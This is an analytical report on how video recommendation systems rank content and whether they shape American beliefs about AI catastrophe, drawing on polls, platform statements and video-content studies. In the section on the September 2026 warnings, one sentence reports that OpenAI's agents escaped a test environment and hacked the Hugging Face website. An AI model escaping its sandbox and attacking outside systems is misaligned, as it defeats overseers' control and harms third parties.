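# How video recommendation systems shape public beliefs about AI catastrophe

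## How video recommenders choose, and how they could change what people believe

A recommender is the software that picks and orders the videos a service shows to a viewer. On TikTok it fills the For You feed, which differs for each account and is where most users spend their time, according to TikTok (2023). On YouTube it fills the home page and the suggestions shown alongside the current video. A recommender can therefore introduce people to a subject they hadn't heard of, such as the possibility that AI will destroy humanity.

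An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills all or most people, or permanently takes control from them. An AI-risk video is one mainly about the possibility of such a catastrophe. The definition excludes videos about AI and jobs, art, deepfakes (realistic fake footage) or data centers, even if they are just as gloomy.

A common worry is that recommenders built to hold attention will favor videos that frighten people. If they do, some of the public's fear of AI could be a by-product of how YouTube and TikTok rank videos. But a recommender could also keep a sober warning from people who would have wanted to hear it. Which effect is more plausible depends a good deal on how the ranking works.

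### Finding candidates, then ranking them

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to score one by one each time somebody opens the app. Recommenders usually handle this in two main stages. Candidate generation cuts the library down to a shortlist, and ranking puts the shortlist in order. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), the newest engineering account from YouTube and Google DeepMind, describes this arrangement for suggestions of what to watch next, with a "pre-ranking" step between the two stages.

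YouTube has long found candidates with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent videos and viewers. The system multiplies a viewer's list with a video's to get a score, and the videos with the highest scores make the shortlist. A 2016 paper by the YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin is the classic description of an early version. Embeddings are still heavily used. The older model that He and colleagues compared with PLUM relies on them, and it contributed to most of the recommendations YouTube was showing. PLUM instead gives each video a short code derived from its text, images and sound. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, takes the codes of roughly the last hundred videos a person watched and generates the codes of videos the person may watch next, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. YouTube already uses PLUM for long videos and Shorts, its short vertical videos.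 In the live tests, YouTube pooled PLUM's suggestions with those of the older models.

During training, PLUM gives similar codes to videos that the same people tend to watch, so an AI-risk video could end up close to videos about asteroid strikes or investing, depending on its audience. PLUM also spreads its recommendations across more videos. He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of each model's recommendations, and PLUM's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. That ought to help niche subjects like AI catastrophe, though the figures describe one source of candidates and not the finished feed.

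According to TikTok, its software starts with videos that have passed moderation and estimates how likely the viewer is to like, share, skip or finish each one, among other things. It combines these estimates into one score per video, sorts the videos by score, and then replaces any that are too similar to the ones next to them. TikTok also applies rules at several points, such as not recommending videos by users under 16.

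YouTube doesn't publish its formula for recommending videos, but a one-page summary from the company groups the evidence about a video's performance into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they stay) and satisfaction (whether they like it or rate it well in a survey). Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that the weights vary between people and over time for the same person. Minutes watched may count for more on a television, and a "like" for more on a phone. PPC Land's report on the interview, *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, notes that YouTube's own staff conducted it and that it included almost no data.

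YouTube developed this mixture in stages, according to a 2021 company post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity. Clicks then became a factor, but people often clicked on videos that weren't what their titles promised, so in 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer these surveys, so a model predicts how the rest would respond.

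How much the surveys count relative to watch time is disputed. Goodrow testified in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial about whether social media companies deliberately made their products addictive to children. Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* (2026) reported that he said "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" as a lawyer showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority. A company can pursue both viewer value and engagement, but without the weights, outsiders can't tell which one YouTube favors when they conflict.

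### A toy example

Suppose a calm video about AI and an alarming one compete for one place on a home page. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Calm video | Alarming video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 4% | 7% |
| Expected minutes after a click | 8 | 6 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Share of viewers who would give four or five stars | 80% | 50% |
| Valued minutes per showing | 0.256 | 0.21 |

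The expected watch time per showing is the chance of a click times the minutes watched after it: 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 minutes for the calm video and 0.07 × 6 = 0.42 minutes for the alarming one. A recommender that ranks by expected watch time therefore puts the alarming video first, although nobody at the company chose alarm and no viewer asked for it. The alarming video ranks higher only because more people click on it, since those who open the calm video watch for longer.

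Accounting for satisfaction can reverse the order. If 80% of the calm video's viewers would rate it highly but only 50% of the alarming video's would, and if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long, the calm video yields 0.256 valued minutes and the alarming one 0.21. The alarming video stays first only if its satisfaction rate is at least 76% of the calm video's (0.32 divided by 0.42), which here means about 61% of its viewers would have to rate it highly.

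Whether a recommender rewards alarm depends on its objective and on how viewers feel afterward, and neither is obvious in advance. Many people may enjoy a frightening video about AI and give it five stars. Satisfaction does not measure accuracy, either. Goodrow conceded that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. However, he also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is YouTube's figure about its own product, and AI-risk videos need not resemble tabloid ones, but it is evidence against the assumption that sensational material always increases watch time.

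Other rules can override the score. YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and uses human evaluators' judgments to train the software that spots them. An evaluator would probably struggle to mark a forecast about future AI as false, so most AI-risk videos probably escape demotion. Another policy may affect them more. According to YouTube's *Recommendations*, the company promotes sources it considers high in quality for news and scientific information, which could favor a broadcaster's report on AI danger over a lone creator's.

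### Where the recommendations appear

Viewers can reach a YouTube video by several routes, which engineers call surfaces. The home page draws mainly on watch history. YouTube says that Up Next, the list of suggestions beside or below a playing video, draws mainly on that video. The Shorts feed plays short videos one after another, and viewers swipe past those they don't like. Search returns videos for a typed query, and the subscriptions page lists new videos from channels the viewer follows.

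These surfaces can differ greatly in how much they personalize. *The Tree of Complexity*, a policy paper published by the organization interface, analyzed records of what YouTube showed about 5,000 volunteers in Germany, who donated the data in the summer of 2021. Among people who looked at the news playlist within the same hour, more than three quarters saw nearly identical lists. Search results varied somewhat more. In Up Next, about half the suggestions came from channels the person followed or had watched. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and the data are five years old, but a study of search results alone would have missed most of the personalization.

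Page layout also affects which videos people see. PPC Land's *YouTube's home feed quietly kills long-form video discovery* described a desktop home page with roughly two long videos for every five Shorts. An hour-long interview with an AI researcher has fewer places to appear on such a page than a Short does, however highly the recommender scores it.

TikTok is simpler in this respect because the For You feed dominates. But the joint venture that now runs TikTok's American business will retrain the recommendation algorithm on data from US users, according to the investment firm Silver Lake, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

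### The 70% figure

People who write about YouTube often say that recommendations account for about 70% of viewing. The number comes from Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, who spoke on a panel at the CES trade show on January 10, 2018. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) reported that he put the share of watching time at more than 70%. CNET first printed 75% and corrected it the same afternoon, but CBS News' *CES* (2018), a copy of the story, still has the 75% figure.

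Neither version explains how YouTube arrived at the figure. Mohan was describing time spent watching, but *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an article from the Washington research institute Brookings, repeats it as "around 70% of total views" with no date. The two measures can differ widely, since a ten-second Short and a two-hour interview each count as one view.

YouTube does not appear to have published a newer percentage. Goodrow wrote in 2021 only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search. The nearest recent number comes from a 2026 study by Metricool, a company that sells social media analytics. eMarketer's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* reports that 61% of views in the study came from the Shorts feed, 11% from subscribers and 9% from search. The study covered 799,718 videos from 71,177 accounts, according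 to Tubefilter's *Are YouTube viewers treating long-form videos like Shorts?* (2026). The 61% can't serve as an update of Mohan's number, which is nearly nine years old and predates Shorts, because Metricool counted views and the figure covers the Shorts feed alone.

Even if the 70% figure were current and exact, it would show less than people assume. It describes how videos reached people, not how much the recommender changed what they watched. Beaupré said in the 2026 interview that viewers watch the channels they subscribe to mostly through the suggested list, and seldom through the subscriptions page. Someone who follows a channel about AI risk and clicks on its new video in that list adds to the total for recommendations, but might have found the video anyway.

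### From a video to a political effect

For recommenders to have shaped public belief about AI catastrophe, several things must all be true:

1. People make AI-risk videos, and enough of them for the subject to turn up in ordinary feeds.
2. The recommender shows those videos more often than some other way of choosing would.
3. Viewers watch them and don't swipe past.
4. Watching changes what viewers believe, and the change lasts.
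5. The new belief affects politics, through votes, pressure on legislators or the priority people give to AI beside other concerns.

Each link between recommendations and beliefs needs its own evidence. Suppose a recommender doubled the share of AI-risk videos in its recommendations from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. An audit, a systematic test of what the recommender shows, might correctly report that increase. A person who sees 500 recommended videos a month would then see one AI-risk video a month instead of one every two months. Their beliefs would change little unless that video were extraordinarily persuasive.

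The second link is the hardest to establish, because a record of what somebody watched mixes what the software offered with what the person picked. If a man's history fills up with AI-risk videos, YouTube may have offered him more and more of them, or it may have offered a bit of everything and he chose those. Beaupré prefers the second kind of explanation. He said of the complaint that YouTube pushes long videos, "Puddles don't cause rain," meaning that the software recommends long videos because people with televisions want them. PPC Land replied that nobody outside the company can separate viewers' demand from the company's product decisions.

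Researchers can partly separate a user's preferences from the recommender's influence by taking away the user's choice of what to click. In a fall 2020 study reported in the Brookings article, 527 YouTube users started from an assigned video and followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the third suggestion, for 20 steps. A browser plug-in recorded every list of suggestions. The rule kept users' tastes from steering the path during the test. But their watch histories already reflected those tastes, and earlier recommendations had helped form those histories, so what a long-time user wants can't be cleanly separated from what the service has taught that user to want.

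A feed can also keep showing videos its viewer no longer wants. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that TikTok shows less of a topic when an account signals disinterest, but that the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again once the signals stopped. Someone who watched a run of AI-risk videos one night and no longer wants them might have to keep signaling disinterest.

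Any claim about the recommender's own influence needs a stated baseline. Amplification is the relative difference between a category's share of the recommended feed and its share of the baseline. If AI-risk videos make up 3% of a feed and 2% of the baseline, the amplification is 50%. The baseline might be the subscriptions page, a list of the most popular videos, or everything on the service about AI, and whether a feed shows amplification can depend on which one is used.

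Creators also respond to what the ranking rewards. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* says of giving an audience what it likes, "If you do that and people watch, the recommendations will follow." YouTube also lets creators test rival titles and thumbnails and picks the winner by watch time, according to its *A/B test titles & thumbnails*. It warns that a channel can suffer if it keeps posting videos its audience doesn't care for, so a channel that has grown by covering AI doom has a reason to keep covering it. If the alarming video in the toy example wins its place week after week, the maker of the calm one may well make the next one alarming. In time, most videos on the subject could be alarming. A recommender that drew from them evenly would then show no amplification, even though its ranking had led creators to make them alarming.

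## What people say they believe about AI catastrophe

In mid-September 2026, nearly two thirds of American adults said advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If recommendation systems have shaped public beliefs about AI catastrophe, answers like these should reflect some of their influence.

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15 about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of the respondents thought AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill everyone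 were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing. Nearly half (48%) said AI was already "good enough" and favored a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay about the survey, adds that 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. The second question is useful because a permanent loss of control would also be an AI catastrophe, and most pollsters ask only about extinction.

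### Why these polls don't form a trend

The difference between 53% and 63% doesn't establish that fear of AI rose by ten points in a year. SmarterArticles draws roughly that conclusion, and credits the rise to a week of public warnings in September 2026. Two other polls from the same year, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show why the comparison is flawed.

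| Poll | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | Adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

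The differences in the table are much more likely to come from pollsters measuring different things than from people changing their minds. A real trend would mean that half of the believers changed their minds by June and that more than twice as many people believed by September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly call the risk moderate, or even significant, and still say that extinction is unlikely. The same person might also be very concerned, since a 10% chance of everyone dying is a good reason for concern.

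The answer scale also affects the results, because a "moderate" option is an easy choice for people who have never thought about the subject. Without the 26% who picked it, the majority in Politico's poll falls to 37%.

People's answers to these questions can also be logically inconsistent. YouGov once asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That category includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so at least as many people ought to be concerned about it as about AI alone. Yet YouGov has recorded higher figures when it named only AI.

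Support for a pause varies just as much with the wording. Just under two thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause "until safety is proven" in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. When Politico asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. Most people seem to want more caution but have no firm view on how much.

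### What has changed since 2023

To measure changes in opinion, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words. Such long-run data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The most useful series on catastrophe comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

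When YouGov first asked 20,810 adults in 2023 about the possibility of AI causing human extinction, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% when it asked again that November. Concern fell to 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the six-point rise barely exceeds. The polls don't show that Americans were more worried about extinction in June 2025 than in 2023.

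Since then, concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two groups were close in 2023 and are now 17 points apart. The national figure must have risen too, unless moderates became much less concerned. Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Both groups of voters were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans agreed that AI's risks are "very serious".

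Any explanation of how recommenders affected these beliefs has to be consistent with that split between liberals and conservatives. The two groups may get different videos, or react differently to the same ones. Or they may be following politicians they trust. President Trump has dismissed the danger of extinction, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

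Three series on AI in general go back further or are more regular, though none of them mentions catastrophe:

- Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026, although concern among adults under 30 has continued to climb.
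- Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.
- Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) and 53% in September 2026.

These surveys don't show the steady rise in fear since 2023 that we would expect if recommenders had been continually frightening the public. Pew's measure of concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI widely known, and then leveled off. YouGov's fell for a while, and Gallup's respondents became more positive about AI before becoming less so. Recommenders might still have kept concern from falling further as people got used to chatbots, or they might have begun to affect it only recently.

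### Agreeing without caring much

Salience is how much weight people give an issue beside others. It differs from agreement, and on AI catastrophe the difference is enormous.

The clearest evidence comes from The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% expected extinction and left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a priority. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter ranked AI highly. Most of the voters who ranked it highly must have had other concerns, perhaps jobs or data centers.

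Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Some respondents may believe in the danger but see nothing they could do about it. Others may agree with an alarming statement in a survey without really believing it, since agreeing has no consequences for them.

Europeans seem to resemble Americans in this respect. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). It concluded that they see AI as making life worse in personal ways, for instance by eroding relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, cites Seismic's data for the finding that AI comes out low when people rank public issues. In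 King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten British respondents were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

Few people mention AI even when asked about human extinction. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), researchers asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. The answers show which threats come to mind most readily, but not how likely people think each one is. Someone could consider AI quite dangerous and still rank it fourth.

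Experts can also look unworried when a survey asks for their greatest worry. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk. This is weak evidence of how many of them consider a catastrophe possible.

People tend to rate everything as important when a survey question doesn't make them choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

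A SmarterArticles essay gives two signs that AI has low salience as a public concern. The stronger one is the size of a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held on AI safety. The other is AI's absence from the 16 national worries that Gallup measured in March 2026, but if Gallup supplied the list, respondents could not have chosen AI.

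Recommenders could separately affect whether people agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and how much the issue is on their minds. One persuasive video might be enough to change someone's answer to a pollster, but getting that person to base their vote on the issue probably takes frequent reminders, which a feed is well placed to supply. A study that measured only agreement would miss the effect of those reminders.

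### The warnings of September 2026

The Politico poll came at the end of a week in which Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly from Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on September 8. He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views by September 10 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*). Coxon began giving interviews the day he posted.

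Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with him the next day. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who put the chance at 11% would count as a non-believer in The Argument's poll. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other researchers backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". On September 11, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Public First began its interviews the following day.

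The warnings and the news coverage probably affected people's answers. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote that the news had reached even her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. She suggested that the public was more willing to listen than before, partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in Britain after the warnings.

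The size of the effect is unknown. The Politico figures come from a single poll taken after the event, and YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives spans three years, so neither isolates that week's effect. Quinnipiac used identical wording in March and late September to ask Americans whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the answers barely changed. This doesn't support the idea that the warnings transformed opinion, but it is weak evidence against it, because people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of the same core questions, one in February and March and the other in June and July. A third round may provide a better test because it could be compared with both.

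The episode also makes it harder to attribute changes in belief to video recommenders. It started with a written post and spread through newspapers, broadcasters and conversation. Clips of Coxon's interviews may well have circulated on YouTube and TikTok too, and recommenders would have treated clicks on them as a sign of interest in AI. An increase in AI-risk videos that month could therefore be a result of public alarm as easily as a cause of it.

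### Would heavy viewers be more worried?

Researchers could ask people where they learn about AI and check whether those who rely on video are more worried. YouGov's survey of late 2024 allows a loosely similar comparison, based on familiarity with AI. In that survey, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of Americans overall, as MarketingProfs reported. People who follow AI closely probably come across more talk of catastrophe, in videos and elsewhere, but they also differ from everyone else in many other ways that could explain the gap.

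Heavy video viewers can be more worried about AI than light viewers even if the videos have no effect. Suppose, for example, that 60% of younger adults and 40% of older adults worry about AI, whatever they watch, and that younger adults make up 80% of heavy viewers but only 20% of light viewers. Then 56% of heavy viewers will be worried (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), compared with 44% of light viewers. A survey would find a 12-point difference that was due entirely to age.

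Researchers can control for age, politics, education or anything else the survey records by comparing heavy and light viewers who match on it. Temperament is harder to control for, and anxious people may both watch more frightening videos and expect worse from AI. Worry can also come before the viewing. Somebody alarmed by a newspaper article about Coxon might search YouTube for more, and the recommender would then suggest similar videos. A survey a month later would record a heavy viewer of AI-risk videos who fears AI, just as it would if the videos had caused the fear.

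Interviewing the same people several times would at least show whether the viewing or the worry came first, particularly if they also shared their watch histories. But a news event could still increase both. Separating the effect of the videos from other influences requires an experiment that randomly assigns who watches them.

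## Who makes videos about AI catastrophe, and how many people see them

Most videos about AI don't discuss catastrophe. In *Memes > Doom* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall analyzed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos on AI, and his figures imply that AI-risk videos drew roughly 2% of the views. Still, a few AI-risk videos have each reached about 10 million views, and advocacy groups are paying for more to be made.

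### Hall's 25,000 videos

Hall's team searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and kept videos from 2026, which together had over 2 billion views. The team transcribed them with Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to classify the transcripts. The models picked out relevant videos that took a stance on AI, rechecked those choices more strictly, and then gave each video a topic from a fixed list. People checked samples to set the cutoffs.

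Hall calls the favorable videos "adopting" and the hostile ones "resisting", because many of the favorable ones use AI without praising it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1. Weighted by views, 43% of the adopting content was AI-made memes and effects, and another 25% was about careers and productivity. The largest topic in the resisting content was the theft of artists' work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19% and job losses at 13%. Existential risk made up 8%, slightly more than data centers and energy at 6%.

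If there is three times as much adopting content as resisting content, resisting content is a quarter of the total. AI-risk videos, at 8% of resisting content, are then 2% of the total (0.25 × 0.08), or 40 million of the 2 billion views.

This calculation treats the 3-to-1 ratio as a ratio of views, but Hall may have been counting videos. In that case, if adopting videos averaged twice as many views as resisting ones, AI-risk videos would have about 1.1% of the views, or 23 million. If adopting videos averaged half as many, AI-risk videos would have 3.2%, or 64 million. The calculation also assumes that the models didn't discard many of the videos behind the 2 billion views. If they did, the 40 million figure is too high, though the 2% share could still be right.

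Hall's category doesn't quite match the definition of an AI-risk video either. His examples include an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, which probably fits. But they also include a TikTok calling AI demonic and another about an Anthropic model getting into the wrong hands.

The keywords may have missed some of the calmest AI-risk videos. A two-hour conversation with an AI researcher might have a neutral title, and the models might discard it for having no clear stance. Hall also didn't collect every video about AI. Padilla (2026), in *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, found 60,603 on YouTube alone by searching for "Artificial Intelligence" over a two-year period. The 40 million views therefore cover only Hall's sample, and the true total for 2026 is probably larger.

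Two of Hall's readers raised other objections. One doubted that AI-made memes belong with positive content, because a clip of dancing pandas expresses no opinion about AI. The memes make up about 32% of the whole sample (43% of the three quarters counted as positive). Without them, the ratio of adopting to resisting content falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, but the share of AI-risk videos rises only from 2% to 3%. The other reader pointed out that views aren't endorsements, since some people watch a video to sneer at it, and that the 3-to-1 ratio may reflect what creators have an incentive to produce. These are good reasons not to treat the ratio as a measure of public opinion. They matter less for measuring exposure, since someone who watches a warning about extinction to mock it has still seen it.

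The more serious problem is that Hall collected his data before Coxon's resignation in September 2026 set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Coxon's post got far more views than earlier ones like it. Fortune (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Views of written posts on X aren't comparable with views of videos, but public interest in the subject clearly jumped, and the share of AI-risk videos probably rose with it, at least for a while.

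Judging by Hall's figures, most Americans who fear an AI catastrophe probably didn't get the idea from recent AI-risk videos. If each of the 40 million views had come from a different American adult, about 15% of adults would have watched one. In the Politico poll that September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. For all of them to have seen one of the year's AI-risk videos, the true number of views would have to be more than four times Hall's, even with no foreign or repeat viewers. Older videos could account for some of the difference, as could clips too short or too mixed to count as AI-risk videos.

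The 2% is also a share of videos about AI, not of all the videos in a person's feed. If one in twenty videos on a home page were about AI (an invented figure), about one in a thousand would be about AI risk.

### What other researchers found in AI videos

Researchers who looked at smaller sets of popular videos found the subject more often, partly because they counted videos that only touch on it. Padilla narrowed his 60,603 videos to the 36,662 in Spanish, then to the 514 whose titles asked what artificial intelligence is, then to the 31 with more than 10,000 views. Six of the 31 mentioned a possible machine uprising, including fears that AI might take control of nuclear weapons and wipe out humanity.

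Six of the 31 videos (19%) mentioned an AI uprising, almost ten times the estimate from Hall's data. But these six were general introductions to AI that mentioned it in passing, and few would qualify as AI-risk videos. Padilla concluded that alarming stories were particularly prevalent, which seems overstated because 25 of the videos didn't include one. He also found that the creators were optimistic about jobs, which they expected AI to make more creative.

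Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, sorted 157 English-language videos into themes. She searched YouTube for "AI", kept videos of at least five minutes in the society and entertainment categories, and ranked them by views, likes, comments and the channel's subscribers. Her theme of "ethical and existential risks" includes 23 videos, or 15%. Only the theme of AI's advances and innovations had more videos, with 43. The theme of job losses had six. In Hall's data, by contrast, job losses drew more views than existential risk.

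Part of the difference comes from her broader theme, which includes ethical dilemmas and hostile behavior by AI as well as extinction. She also worked only from titles and descriptions, which could inflate the number because creators tend to put the most alarming part of a video in its title. But she avoided distressing subjects such as autonomous weapons, which could lower it.

The oldest of these studies, *Rage against the machine* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024), analyzed easily accessible YouTube videos from 2018, when public attention to AI briefly peaked. Schwarz and Unselt recorded how much of a threat to society each video described and how much efficacy it offered, meaning the sense that something effective can be done. The videos fell into four patterns: high threat, high efficacy, a balance of the two, and no threat. The balanced and no-threat patterns were the most common. Schwarz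 and Unselt thought these mostly positive or neutral videos adequately addressed neither the risks nor what society should do about them.

Videos that teach people how AI works have also said little about its dangers. *Visions of a Discipline* (2024) examined the 20 most-watched introductory AI courses on YouTube, which total 92.2 hours and have close to 50 million viewers. The courses conveyed excitement about AI's power to transform society but did not meaningfully engage with its ethical or social problems. Their audience is about as large as that of all the AI-risk videos in Hall's sample combined, although the courses had years longer to reach it.

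In a much larger study now under way, Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. According to UC Davis, she wants to know what information the videos contain, whom they treat as experts, how they explain AI and how viewers respond. Her preliminary impressions are that the videos vary widely and that AI generated some of them. Because the database covers seven years and starts before ChatGPT's release, it could show whether AI-risk videos have become more common, which none of the finished studies can do.

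### Who pays for the videos

Many of the popular AI-risk videos in Hall's data are interviews with Hinton and other famous figures, or summaries of their views. These need no sponsor, because a podcaster can make them for the advertising income. But organizations that want the public to take AI catastrophe seriously have also started to pay for videos.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, reaches far more people through other creators' channels than through its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on ControlAI's channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, got 1.8 million. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour,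 in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, count 14 collaborations with creators so far, some paid and some free.

The sponsor of such a video reaches an audience to whom YouTube already recommends the channel. YouTube would probably have recommended the episode to regular SciShow viewers whatever it was about, so its 1.8 million views aren't evidence that YouTube favors AI risk as a subject. Sponsoring a video also doesn't guarantee that the host agrees with the sponsor. Green told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us, though he takes the other views seriously.

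ControlAI also buys advertisements. Miotti and colleagues, who run the organization, put its reach at about 200 million impressions, paid and unpaid. They think a yearly budget of $50 million, with $16 million spent directly on ads, would buy around 2 billion impressions in the United States. At $9 per thousand impressions, the average price they cite for YouTube, $16 million would buy about 1.8 billion. An impression means only that the ad appeared on a screen. YouTube delivers ads through a separate system from its recommender, so anyone auditing its recommendations has to record ads separately.

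Other funders support creators directly. The Future of Life Institute describes its *Digital Media Accelerator* as a program for creators who raise awareness of developments in AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the program has funded 30 projects since 2025. According to its application form, the institute plans to spend $100,000 a month.

The Frame Fellowship brings creators to the San Francisco area for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts during that time to be about AI's impact on society. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by one of its founders, more than 150 people applied for the first round in early 2026 and 11 got in. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second group of 14. The 60% can include videos on topics other than AI risk, such as automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI mainly in connection with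 jobs.

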